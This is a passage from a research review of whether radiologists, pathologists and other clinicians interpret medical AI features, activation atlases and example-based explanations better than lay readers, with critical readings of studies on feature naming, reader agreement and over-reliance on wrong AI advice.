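Radiologists don't seem to be better than other people at visual tasks outside their field. Nodine and colleagues found that radiologists were no better than lay people at searching for Waldo, a character hidden in crowded scenes in children's books, or for the word NINA in drawings. Waite and colleagues describe a study in which people with different amounts of radiological experience were equally good at finding hospitals on a map and picking out an odd shape. Sheridan and Reingold reviewed other experiments in which medical experts had ordinary memory for everyday scenes and objects.

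Skill at reading images is narrow even within radiology. Learning to read chest X-rays does not directly transfer to mammograms, so a chest radiologist is only partly a domain expert on a panel of mammograms.

Many of these studies had few experts, so they cannot rule out a small general advantage, and neither can the 23-person comparison of machine-learning experts and lay people. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) found that experts in medical images were less susceptible to visual illusions than other people. Practice with medical images may change how people judge an object against its surroundings, which would be a broader benefit than knowing what disease looks like, but still far from a general talent for finding patterns.

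### How much novices can learn

Practice seems to produce the skill, so researchers have tried giving novices a short version of that practice. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans trained 15 people with no medical background, without telling them what to look for. In each of nine sessions, participants judged 720 mammograms as normal or abnormal, learning the correct answer after each. That gave each participant 6,480 viewings, more than the roughly 5,000 mammograms the radiologists in the 2021 study read in a year.

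The gains were small. Average d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.38, which was not statistically significant (p = .077), and fell back to 0.26 about a week later. The chance that a participant rated a random abnormal mammogram above a random normal one rose only from 58.2% to 58.9%. Participants also became more willing to call any mammogram abnormal.

Nine of the 15 tended to improve over the training sessions. As a group, these "learners" gained a significant 0.21 in d′ on the final test, including on mammograms without a visible lesion, but they did not keep the gain. The researchers identified the learners by their progress in training, so the group's gain is weaker evidence than an improvement across all 15 would have been.

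In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023), DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues had more success with much less training. They taught 20 undergraduates to sort microscope images of skin tissue into normal tissue and four kinds of disease. A program adapted the order of the images to each student's progress and highlighted the diseased area after each diseased image. Training took 45 minutes on average and included about 315 image viewings.

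The students then saw images for half a second each and judged whether they were normal. Their d′ was 1.06 overall and 1.03 on images they had not seen before. They could also name the kind of disease more often than chance, though not well (d′ = 0.41).

The images differed in difficulty, and only the tissue students saw where the disease was, so these scores are not evidence that skin tissue takes 45 minutes to learn and mammograms take years. DiGirolamo and colleagues also had no untrained group for comparison and tested the students immediately, so they could not measure how much the training added or how long the effect lasted. Still, in under an hour a lay reader can learn to see some of what an expert sees, at least for a few well-defined categories, so an audit might be able to train its lay readers instead of replacing them with experts.

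### One mechanism or several

Researchers use "holistic" for several abilities that may not have the same cause. They mainly disagree about whether the first impression includes location. In Kundel's model, it tells the expert where to look. Evans and colleagues argue that gist is a general sense that something is wrong, without a location. In one of their experiments, radiologists could tell that a briefly shown image was abnormal but were at chance when asked where the abnormality was. Radiologists could also detect abnormality from the healthy breast of a woman with cancer, which supports the same view because there was no lesion to locate.

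Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) disagree in *Finding cancer in mammograms*. Their radiologists both detected and located abnormalities better than chance after 250 milliseconds. Carrigan and colleagues suggest that imprecise pointing and lucky guesses can make people seem to detect abnormalities without locating them. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (2021) concludes that there are probably two types of gist, one with a location and one without.

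Another problem is that some of what looks like seeing the whole image at once could be a very fast search. Kundel's holistic stage lasts about a second. Attention can move several times faster than the eyes, according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019). An expert's attention might jump to a small, white, round spot before the eyes follow, and an eye tracker would record only the eyes' quick arrival at the spot.

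Litchfield and Donovan found the result that is hardest to reconcile with the holistic model. They gave viewers a 250-millisecond preview of a medical image, then let them search it through a small window that moved with their gaze. If the first glimpse guides the search, the preview should have helped experts. It did not make them more accurate, and sometimes viewers did worse. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the preview didn't help because the window prevented experts from updating their overall impression as they searched. This could be right, but it means giving up the simpler claim that experts rely mostly on the first glimpse.

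In *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception*, Park, Azer and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two kinds of processing mathematically. Thirteen experienced and 13 inexperienced people saw each mammogram for half a second and then again for two and a half seconds, rating their confidence each time. The researchers fitted the ratings with a model that combines a graded sense of abnormality with all-or-nothing detection of a particular lesion. The experienced group had a stronger graded sense from the first look, and it did not clearly improve with the second. The second look did improve their detection of particular lesions, but it did not improve the inexperienced group's.

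This supports the idea of two processes, but separating them depends on the model's assumptions about how each affects confidence. The "normal" mammograms also came from benign cases with masses or calcium deposits, so participants had to tell harmless lesions from dangerous ones.

DiGirolamo and colleagues found a similar split in their students. Those who had learned the normal tissue fastest were better at detecting disease when they said they "knew" the answer. When students said they were guessing, they still beat chance (d′ = 0.68), but their scores were not clearly related to how fast they had learned. The researchers took this as evidence of separate conscious and unconscious processes. However, people usually do worse when they are less confident, so the lower score for guesses does not in itself require a second process.

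The dispute over whether experts locate an abnormality or only sense that one is present matters for panels of top-activating examples. A reader who can locate what looks wrong can point to it and describe it. A reader with only a general sense of abnormality might pick the right image in a forced-choice test but be unable to name the feature. Researchers who only ask experts to name features could miss this ability.

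### Predictions for panels of medical images

The following are predictions, and the experiments described here did not test them on feature panels.

Radiologists should recognize a clinical pattern in a panel of top-activating X-rays faster than lay readers do. Researchers could show each panel for a few seconds and ask for a description, then repeat the test with unlimited time. If lay readers then did as well as radiologists, expertise would mainly save time. Turning the X-rays upside down should hurt radiologists most when the feature detects something that depends on the layout of the whole chest, such as an enlarged heart, and least when it detects a small round nodule.

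Radiologists should also make finer distinctions than novices. Fluid and pneumonia can both appear as a white area low in the chest. Suppose a feature responds to fluid but not pneumonia. If the forced-choice test pairs an X-ray showing fluid with one showing clear lungs, both groups should do well by matching overall appearance. If it pairs fluid with pneumonia, radiologists should do much better than novices. The usual test uses new images from opposite ends of the ranking, so it could miss this difference.

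Finer distinctions could also mislead radiologists. If the feature responds to any white area at the bottom of the image, and all nine exemplars happen to show fluid, the label "fluid" is too narrow. A lay reader who wrote "white at the bottom" would predict the feature's activations better.

Finally, radiologists may overlook shared properties that they were trained to ignore. A property with no diagnostic meaning, such as the style of the letter marking the left or right side of the body, would test this better than the drainage tube, because radiologists check the position of tubes as part of their work. Researchers could build panels in which all the exemplars share such a marker and the contrast images do not, then ask each group to list everything the exemplars have in common. If radiologists mentioned the marker less often than lay readers or machine-learning experts did, the result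 would support the information-reduction hypothesis and would resemble *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. If they mentioned it just as often, radiologists would seem able to notice such details when the task calls for it.

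## Clinicians and pathologists reading the features of medical models

*Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (Wu, Peck and colleagues, 2018) describes how two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, all coauthors, interpreted selected units from the late layers of four networks trained to detect cancer in mammograms. For each unit, the experts looked at the small image patches that activated it most, with the active region highlighted, and could open the whole mammogram that a patch came from. They wrote down what the unit seemed to detect and how that related to breast cancer.

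The three readers described 134 units. Many descriptions matched terms in BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms, such as masses with spiky edges and scattered calcium deposits. The networks' training labels recorded only cancer or no cancer, not these categories. Other units responded to the chest muscle or to tissue near the nipple. Some responded to both masses and calcium deposits, and some had no clear connection with cancer.

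In the follow-up *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) chose the 60 units that most often influenced one network's decisions. They measured a unit's influence as its highest activation on an image multiplied by its weight in the network's last layer. A radiologist and a medical physicist saw dozens of patches per unit, and at least one of the two readers named a medical phenomenon for 45 of the 60.

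One expert's opinion was enough for a unit to count, and the researchers did not report how often the two experts agreed. The form included a question about how each phenomenon related to breast cancer, which may have encouraged the experts to look for disease. The researchers did not ask them to predict activations on new patches, but did compare their names for the units with the written reports on the same mammograms. The average word-similarity score for the most influential unit was 0.627. This score is hard to interpret because any two descriptions of breast tissue are likely to share some vocabulary, and the researchers gave no score for names from randomly chosen units.

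In a similar, more recent study, *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), researchers ran 10,000 normal and 10,000 tumor patches through a pathology model with a sparse autoencoder and asked pathologists to name features from the ten patches that most activated each one. Some features responded to artifacts in a collection of prostate biopsies. This is weak evidence against the prediction that experts overlook whatever has no diagnostic meaning, because pathologists learn to recognize artifacts as part of their work.

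arXiv appears to have no study from 2025 or 2026 in which radiologists name or check features by looking at their top-activating examples, though a medical journal may have published one. The closest study is *RadPRISM* (2026), in which six radiology residents, supervised by two senior radiologists, checked a chest X-ray model's output on 200 X-rays. They judged whether the model had classified 19 concepts correctly, highlighted the right area and retrieved suitable phrases from reports. The researchers had chosen the 19 concepts in advance, so the residents did not have to work out what a feature responds to.

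### Four pathologists and an activation atlas

The most detailed recent measurements of how much experts agree come from synthetic images. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, studied UNI, a large network trained on microscope images of tissue. They added a final layer that classifies small image patches, and trained it separately for several tasks. One task was to distinguish nine types of tissue found in and around bowel cancer, such as fat, muscle and tumor. The other tasks each used a different set of cancers as classes.

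Gustav and colleagues made two kinds of synthetic image. A *class visualization* is a feature visualization that maximizes the network's score for a whole class, such as "fat". An *activation atlas* is a map of the patterns of activation inside the network. They made it in four steps:

1. They ran all the training patches through the network and recorded the activations at layer 14 of 24.
2. A program called t-SNE placed the patches on a flat map, with patches that produced similar activations close together.
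3. They divided the map into a grid, 10 by 10 for the tissue types and 20 by 20 for the cancers, and averaged the activations within each cell to get a target f\*.
4. For each cell, they adjusted a random image until its own activations f(image) were as close as possible to the target, by minimizing ‖f(image) − f\*‖².

The result is a grid of pictures in which neighboring pictures should look alike. Each picture represents a region of the network's activations rather than a single feature, and the average it is based on may not match any real piece of tissue. The experiment is therefore related to one that uses an exemplar panel, but not equivalent to it.

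Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, independently labeled real patches, class visualizations and atlas cells. They either chose one class from a list or marked the image as uncertain. The table gives kappa for all four pathologists together.

| Images | Classes to choose from | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real patches | Nine tissue types | 0.75 |
| Atlas cells | Nine tissue types | 0.58 |
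| Class visualizations | Nine tissue types | 0.31 |
| Atlas cells | Adenocarcinoma, lymphoma, sarcoma, melanoma | 0.82 |
| Atlas cells | The same, with colon and rectal adenocarcinoma separate | 0.59 |
| Atlas cells | Adenocarcinoma, two kidney cancers, one other lung cancer | 0.30 |
| Atlas cells | Eleven cancers, with adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |
| Atlas cells | Eleven cancers, all separate | 0.11 |

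The rows for the nine tissue types are the easiest to compare because only the images change. Agreement was best on real tissue and worst on class visualizations. In the class visualizations, the pathologists could recognize fat and lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) but often disagreed about muscle and the connective tissue around a tumor, which both stain pink and contain long, thin cells. Atlas cells did better than class visualizations, perhaps because each one is made to match an average of real activations rather than to maximize a score.

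The paper's summary reports a kappa of 0.82 for coarse cancer groups, but that result holds only for the smallest set of cancers. With a different set of four groups, kappa was 0.30. Both sets had four groups, so the number of choices can't explain the drop. The groups in the first set look very different, while the second set includes two cancers of the same organ. Kappa also tends to be lower when one answer dominates, and five of the eight cancers in the second set count as adenocarcinomas.

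Gustav and colleagues argue that the pathologists disagreed about the atlas where real tissue is ambiguous. This is plausible for cancers of the colon and rectum, which look alike under a microscope. But it doesn't explain the drop in agreement from 0.75 to 0.31, since the pathologists agreed well about real images of the same nine tissue types. The synthetic images must have lost or distorted something the pathologists rely on.

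The network classified 92% of real patches correctly for the nine tissue types and 86% for the eleven cancers, so a kappa of 0.11 on the atlas does not mean that it confuses the cancers. The pathologists may have been unable to see differences that the network uses, or those differences may emerge only after layer 14.

### Why agreement does not make a reading faithful

A reading is *faithful* if it describes what the network responds to. Kappa cannot measure faithfulness because it is calculated only from the readers' answers, not from the network's activations.

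In the example of the nine X-rays with fluid and a tube, suppose that ten radiologists all write "fluid" but the feature responds only to the tube. They would all agree on the wrong explanation. Shared training makes this mistake more likely because people learn to notice the same things and use the same names for them. Lay people also have shared habits, and the crowd workers who judged partly covered photographs agreed more than chance even without seeing a panel.

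Gustav and colleagues describe agreement as "consistency of morphological interpretation, not model validation". Low agreement is more informative than high agreement, because if two readers give incompatible names to a feature with a single meaning, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate the group can be. This inference is less certain for an atlas cell, which can average patches from several classes and may have more than one reasonable label.

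The same study includes a better check, which compares the pathologists' labels with labels computed from the network itself. For each atlas cell, the researchers calculated roughly how much its activations push the network toward each class. They did this by multiplying the activations by the gradient of the class score, which measures how much the score changes when an activation changes slightly. For the nine tissue types, the resulting labels matched the pathologists' labels about as well as the pathologists matched one another, but the match was worse for the finer cancer classes.

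That is some evidence that the pathologists' labels were faithful in the easier task, but only at the level of the class. A pathologist could identify fat from the large empty cells while the network identifies it from the overall paleness of the patch.

Gustav and colleagues also labeled the atlas cells with DreamSim, the model of human similarity judgments that later replaced crowd workers in the photograph experiments. It compared each cell with real patches whose class was known. Its agreement with the pathologists varied a lot, but in some comparisons fell within the range of their agreement with one another. DreamSim has no training in pathology, so a lay reader with labeled reference images might also manage some of these judgments by matching appearance, though nobody has tested this.

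### How medical features get their names

Most recent studies name medical features without asking anyone to read a panel of top-activating examples. In Abdulaal and colleagues' SAE-Rad, for example, a language model names the features from radiologists' reports alone.

These names can include only what radiologists chose to write down. In one of the paper's examples, the radiologist's report leaves out a dialysis catheter that is visible in the X-ray. Radiologists also have little reason to mention the letter that marks the left or right side of the body. If a feature responds to that letter, the language model will probably name it after whatever disease its top images share. A method that uses reports can therefore miss what experts tend to overlook, even though no expert looks at the panel.

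Abdulaal and colleagues recruited a specialist radiologist, who checked 165 sentences from 30 reports by SAE-Rad and two other systems. SAE-Rad's sentences needed 7% fewer edits. This review tested the finished reports, not the names of the features. A feature that detects tubes but is misnamed "fluid" would still produce a correct sentence for most patients, because tubes and fluid usually occur together.

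Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, examined MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports from chest X-rays. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, 50 examples for each feature and had it name the feature from text alone, because other researchers had questioned whether such models could read X-rays reliably. A language model then used the name to predict whether the feature would be active on up to 200 new examples.

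They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that were real) and recall (the share of real activations that were predicted). Only 288 of the 16,384 features scored above 0.75, and about 7,500 scored below 0.5, which they give as the score for guessing. Recall was usually higher than precision, so the names tended to be too broad. The best-scoring features included one for placing or removing chest tubes (0.96) and one for the word "however" in a report (0.93).

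Some of the low-scoring features may have no single meaning. Others may respond to something in the X-ray that the text never mentions but that a radiologist might have been able to name. A text-only test can't distinguish these cases.

Even a name that predicts activation well can be a poor guide to what the feature does. Bouzid and colleagues increased the activation of individual features, had a language model judge how the draft reports changed, and found more unrelated changes than relevant ones. One feature, named "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery", had an F1 of 0.86. When they increased its activation for one patient, the wording added to the draft described a collapsed lung and fluid on the left side but did not mention a telephone call.

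*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* used MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, to name each feature from five top-activating images chosen to be dissimilar, along with details such as the type of scan and the patient's age. A second copy of MedGemma was then given the images and ranked five possible names. It put the correct name first for 83 of 100 features from one network and 70 of 100 from another, compared with the 20 expected from guessing.

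The test covered the 100 features per network whose top images had the most consistent anatomy. The wrong names belonged to other features, so the second copy could often succeed just by recognizing the organ or the type of scan. The two copies also had identical training and would tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement has the same weakness as agreement between pathologists. The scans were of normal anatomy, so the test does not show whether MedGemma could name a feature for a disease. The researchers call expert evaluation "a key next step".

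### Names from pathologists' outlines

Experts can also name features indirectly, by marking structures in images without seeing the features. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) compared the image regions that activated a mammogram model's features with regions annotated as masses or suspicious calcium deposits. Many of the top features matched the annotated regions, but Nakka also found confounding factors that influenced the model.

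Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, built the names into the training of their autoencoder. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands, using patterns numbered 3 to 5. In an existing dataset, three pathologists had each outlined arrangements such as cribriform glands, which look like a sieve. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained a simple layer to predict, from 2,048 features, what share of the three had marked each small area of tissue. If two had marked an area, the target was two-thirds, so the training data preserved their disagreement.

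A penalty pushed the layer to use as few features as possible for each arrangement, and the features it kept were named after that arrangement. This gave 69 features names from six arrangements. The training also adjusted the autoencoder, so it partly shaped the features to fit the names, rather than only naming features that already existed. This method also cannot name a feature for anything outside the pathologists' categories.

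Zafeiriou and colleagues then tested whether the grading network depends on the named features by setting them to zero. Removing each pattern's named features eliminated 98% of the areas that the network had assigned to pattern 3, 90% for pattern 5 and 49% for pattern 4. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features for each pattern, matched in number and in how often they were active. On a sample of 100 slides, the resulting changes in the number of areas ranged from a 15% fall to a 31% rise.

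This is direct evidence about the network, which agreement between readers cannot provide. It shows that the grade depends on the features, but not that every name is right. Five features are named comedonecrosis, or dead tissue at the center of a tumor gland. On held-out tissue, only one of the five was more strongly associated with comedonecrosis than with any other arrangement. Most of them also belong to the set for cords, or strands of tumor cells, because comedonecrosis and cords often occur together. A pathologist who saw these features' top images might have noticed the overlap, or might have chosen different names.

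### Doctors predicting activations from a description

In one recent study, medical experts did predict when features would be active, although they worked with text. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained sparse autoencoders for medical search, where a system finds passages that answer a question. A small version of MedGemma read the five passages and five questions that activated each feature most, along with two passages that did not activate it, then labelled the feature with a topic, a short description and some keywords.

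Five medical experts each read 30 pairs of a feature description and a passage, and rated from 1 to 4 whether the feature would be active on the passage. The feature was active in half of the pairs. Bouchacourt and Brison averaged the five ratings for each pair, and the averages were correct for 27 of the 30. In the other three, the feature was active but the experts' average rating was on the inactive side.

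With only 30 passages, the 95% interval for this 90% accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. The figure also comes from averaging the doctors' judgments, which cancels out some individual errors, so a single doctor would probably do somewhat worse.

The features were unusually easy as well. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 at random from the 60 that scored highest in an automated test of the same kind. For one of their autoencoders, that test covered 2,379 features, so 60 would be the top 2.5%. The result shows that doctors can use good descriptions of the clearest features, but it provides little evidence about the rest.

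The doctors also never saw the exemplars. They read a language model's description of them, so the hardest part of reading a panel, working out what the examples share, was already done. This seems to matter, because in the automated test a language model predicted activations less accurately from the raw passages and questions than from the description. Its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.31 with the raw examples and 0.44 with the description. The raw examples also did worse than the description on all five collections of text that the autoencoder had not trained on.

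Language models also agreed with one another least when they worked from the raw examples. If people are similar, doctors who read the raw examples directly would be less accurate and disagree more than the five doctors in this study. But these were small language models, and a doctor may be much better at seeing what ten medical texts have in common.

### What lay readers might have done

None of these studies included lay readers, so we can't tell how much medical training affected the readings. They also had no separate group of machine-learning experts. The specialists may also have known more about neural networks than most doctors do. Coauthors read the mammogram patches for the 2018 study and did the pathological examination for Gustav and colleagues, and Bouchacourt and Brison's experts were clinicians working with the company that ran the study.

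Comparing experts with lay readers would be difficult for the atlas, because someone who has never heard of stroma, the connective tissue around a tumor, cannot choose it from a list, even if they can see that two pictures show the same thing. A short lesson could help, like the 45-minute one that taught undergraduates to sort images of skin tissue. Alternatively, all the readers could group the pictures by similarity without naming them, which would test what they see separately from what they can name.

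The search features would be much easier to test on lay people. Bouchacourt and Brison told the language model to use plain language, such as "heart attack" instead of "MI". Many of the inactive passages were probably about other subjects, so a careful reader could often answer by matching words. In the automated test, a list of each feature's most distinctive words worked about as well as the full description.

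Medical knowledge could even be a disadvantage here. One of Bouchacourt and Brison's features, named "laboratory", was inactive on a passage that recommends regular blood lipid and liver function tests but does not contain the word. A doctor knows that these are laboratory tests and might well predict that the feature would be active. A lay reader who just looked for the word would correctly predict that it would be inactive.

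## Similar cases shown beside a diagnosis: clinicians and lay people compared

Some diagnostic systems support a prediction by showing past cases similar to the patient's. Researchers have tested this with both doctors and lay people, but they have rarely tested panels of top-activating examples with both groups. Unlike those panels, however, similar cases explain a single prediction rather than a feature.

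To find similar cases, a program records the network's internal numbers for the patient's image as a list a. It does the same for every stored image, giving a list b for each, and picks the images whose lists are closest to a. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which reaches 1 when the two lists are proportional. Every number in the list counts, so a retrieved X-ray might resemble the patient's because of the fluid, the drainage tube or the shape of the chest. A panel depends on only one feature, and it stays the same whichever patient the doctor is examining.

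The reader's task differs too, because someone who sees similar cases beside a diagnosis only has to decide whether to accept it. The results are therefore most relevant to panels that already have a name, such as those for a feature that a language model has labeled "fluid". Like the diagnosis, the name is a kind of advice, and the reader has to decide whether the exemplars support it.

### Lay people judging moles

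Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors on photographs of skin. Nature Medicine published the study in 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

The lay people had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from ordinary moles. After a short lesson on the warning signs and some practice questions, each person judged 12 photographs twice. A neural network had classified ten of them correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants first answered without seeing the network's prediction, and the others saw it from the start.

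All participants saw the network's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw a heat map of the regions that contributed to the prediction, a third also saw three similar photographs, and a fourth also read an explanation by the language model GPT-4V. The researchers had given GPT-4V the prediction and asked it for reasons, even when the prediction was wrong.

Overall, accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points.

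| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the bare prediction, similar photographs added 2.3 points when the AI was right and subtracted another 2.4 when it was wrong. This would be expected if the photographs made the prediction more convincing without helping people judge it, but the extra effect could be due to chance (p = .46). Only the language-model text clearly widened the gap between right and wrong predictions (p = .035).

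How the researchers chose the photographs may explain part of this. All three showed the condition the network had predicted, so when it mistook an ordinary mole for melanoma, the participant saw three melanomas and no ordinary moles, as in a panel without contrast images. A lay person could spot the error only by noticing that the new mole looked different from the three melanomas.

The overall gain also depended on how often the AI was right. If the changes in the table stayed the same, the gains and losses from similar photographs would cancel out for lay people when the AI was right about 61% of the time (17.0 / (10.9 + 17.0) ≈ 0.61). Below that, they would do better alone.

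### Doctors and medical students on a harder task

The primary care doctors had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, without a list of options. The photographs covered 34 conditions, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI's help, the doctors' first answer was correct for 11.5% of photographs. With it, this rose by an average of 21.5 percentage points.

Doctors who saw similar photographs gained 21.0 points in accuracy, and those who saw only the prediction gained 25.8, but the difference was not significant (p = .47). With similar photographs, the gain was about 26 points larger when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Wrong predictions changed the doctors' accuracy by about 2 points or less with every kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues concluded that doctors were resilient to the AI's errors, while lay people were not.

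The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the doctors had few correct answers to lose. Similar photographs shown with a wrong prediction lowered lay people's accuracy by 17 points from about 70%, a loss of roughly a quarter of their correct answers. The doctors started at 11.5%, so losing a quarter of their correct answers would lower their accuracy by less than 3 points. If the 153 doctors were spread evenly over the eight versions of the experiment, about 19 answered alone and then saw similar photographs. Each would have seen two or three wrong predictions, for a total of about 50 answers, so a 3-point loss would be one or two answers.

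Because the two experiments were not directly comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They counted how many people in each group were "deferential", meaning they answered correctly only when the AI was right. The share was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (p = .037). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = .005).

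This measure mixes deference with knowledge. Suppose a doctor ignores the AI on two photographs where it is wrong, and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each one correctly. The doctor will misdiagnose both 78% of the time (0.885² ≈ 0.78) and could then count as deferential. People with more knowledge would look less deferential even if they were just as willing to follow the AI.

### Radiologists and other doctors given wrong advice

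Chest X-rays allow a closer comparison, because radiologists and other doctors can attempt the same cases. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case history and written advice. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

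Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better, so by this measure expertise gave no protection against wrong advice. Radiologists did better on two other measures. Among them, 28% rejected all the wrong advice, compared with 17% of the other doctors, and 28% were wrong every time the advice was wrong, compared with 42% of the other doctors. These percentages have the same weakness as the count of deferential doctors, because a radiologist is more likely to know the right answer regardless of the advice.

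Everyone in the experiment received advice, so it can't show how much incorrect advice lowered either group's accuracy from its normal level. It also included no example images, so it doesn't test how examples affect either group.

The same team later added a simple visual explanation. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave doctors only correct advice, with or without marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that 106 radiologists and 117 other doctors took part. The marks improved the other doctors' performance by 5.7% (p = .042) and the radiologists' by 3.4% (p = .12).

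The gain was significant in one group and not in the other, but that does not show that the groups differ, and the two gains are only about 2 points apart. The direction of the difference fits the experiment in which students partly caught up with radiologists when a star marked the possible location of a lung nodule. But because all the advice was correct, readers would have scored the same whether they checked the marks or simply trusted them.

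### Prototypes in lung scans and ultrasound

Some networks compare each new image with *prototypes*, which are typical training images or parts of them, and show the prototypes as an explanation. In *Proto-Caps*, a network that predicts whether lung nodules are cancerous, each prototype illustrates one property, such as how round the nodule is or how sharp its edge is. Such a prototype is closer to a feature exemplar than a similar case is, although the designers chose the properties in advance and trained the network to recognize each one.

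Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, showed 36 nodules to six radiologists. The radiologists saw only the network's prediction for 12 nodules, the prediction and a score for each property for another 12, and the prediction, scores and prototypes for the last 12. The network was wrong for half of the nodules.

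The radiologists were most accurate with prototypes when the network was right, but when it was wrong, prototypes made them less accurate than the prediction alone did. Scores alone made little difference in those cases. This matches the pattern for lay people shown similar photographs, even though four of the six radiologists had more than nine years' experience. But there were only six nodules for each combination of explanation and correctness. If each explanation came with its own nodules, as the description suggests, some sets may have been harder than others. The radiologists also judged a single flat slice, whereas they normally scroll through the whole scan.

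Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found more variation between individuals. At the University of Oxford, they asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally do this by measuring the head, so none of the ten was an expert at judging age by eye.

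Each clinician estimated the age for 65 images in three stages, first alone, then with the network's estimate, and finally with prototypes as well. The prototypes were highlighted parts of training images, and the instructions explained them with the phrase "this looks like that".

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the network's estimate, and to 14.3 with prototypes. The second drop was not significant (p = .6), and practice could also have contributed to it. The effect varied widely between clinicians. With prototypes, two clinicians' errors fell by 7.1 days, while two others' rose by more than 4 days. Six clinicians improved and four got worse. The network's error was 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimate.

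### Feeling helped

The accuracy results don't measure whether readers felt that the examples helped, and that feeling often didn't match the results. Xu and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer. Confidence is not quite the same as feeling helped, but it shows whether people thought they were doing better. The table gives the average changes in points on a 100-point scale.

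| Shown with the prediction | Lay accuracy | Lay confidence | Doctors' accuracy | Doctors' confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | +4.8 | +1.9 | +25.8 | +1.8 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +0.8 | +21.6 | +2.8 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +1.3 | +21.0 | +2.4 |
| Language-model text | +7.7 | +1.9 | +17.7 | +3.5 |

Among doctors, the text raised confidence the most and accuracy the least, and the bare prediction did the reverse. The differences between explanations are too uncertain to rank them firmly, but there is no sign that doctors gained more confidence from the explanations that helped them more. One benefit of the text was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with it than without AI.

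In the 2021 X-ray study, radiologists distinguished right from wrong advice better in their ratings than in their decisions. They rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, compared with a difference of 0.4 points among the other doctors. The radiologists also rated advice lower when it supposedly came from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect their accuracy. In the 2023 study, the AI label raised radiologists' confidence by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

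Of the six radiologists who used Proto-Caps, three said the prototypes were rather helpful for judging whether a nodule was cancerous, and four said the prototypes made their work easier. One said the examples could draw attention to parts of a nodule that a radiologist had overlooked. But when the network was wrong, the radiologists' confidence in its prediction tended to rise as they saw more explanation.

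The Oxford clinicians judged the prototypes more accurately. Clinicians whose errors had fallen tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped them (r = −0.74, p = .014), but the match was imperfect. The clinician whose error rose most, by 4.6 days, wrote only that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its answer. Across all ten clinicians, confidence rose slightly with prototypes, but trust in the network did not.

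Two studies of skin cancer also found that confidence and accuracy need not rise together. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, gave 116 participants explanations based on the signs dermatologists look for. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence and trust but not their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the overall accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the AI alone to 82.7% with explanations, but 20 of them did worse.

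### Checking the example or discounting the advice

If experts are harder to mislead than lay people, it may be because they check the example against their own knowledge and see that it doesn't fit. Or they may trust their own judgment and so give less weight to any advice, good or bad. Only the ability to check would make an expert a better reader of panels of top-activating examples, because a radiologist who distrusts every proposed name for a feature would also reject the correct ones.

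Xu favors the explanation that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI's answer against it, as Xu told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The experiment did not test this directly, and the doctors' initial diagnoses were wrong almost nine times in ten.

The two explanations predict different responses to good advice. Let a be a group's accuracy alone, r its accuracy with right advice and w its accuracy with wrong advice. Then

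uptake of right advice = (r − a) / (1 − a)

loss to wrong advice = (a − w) / a

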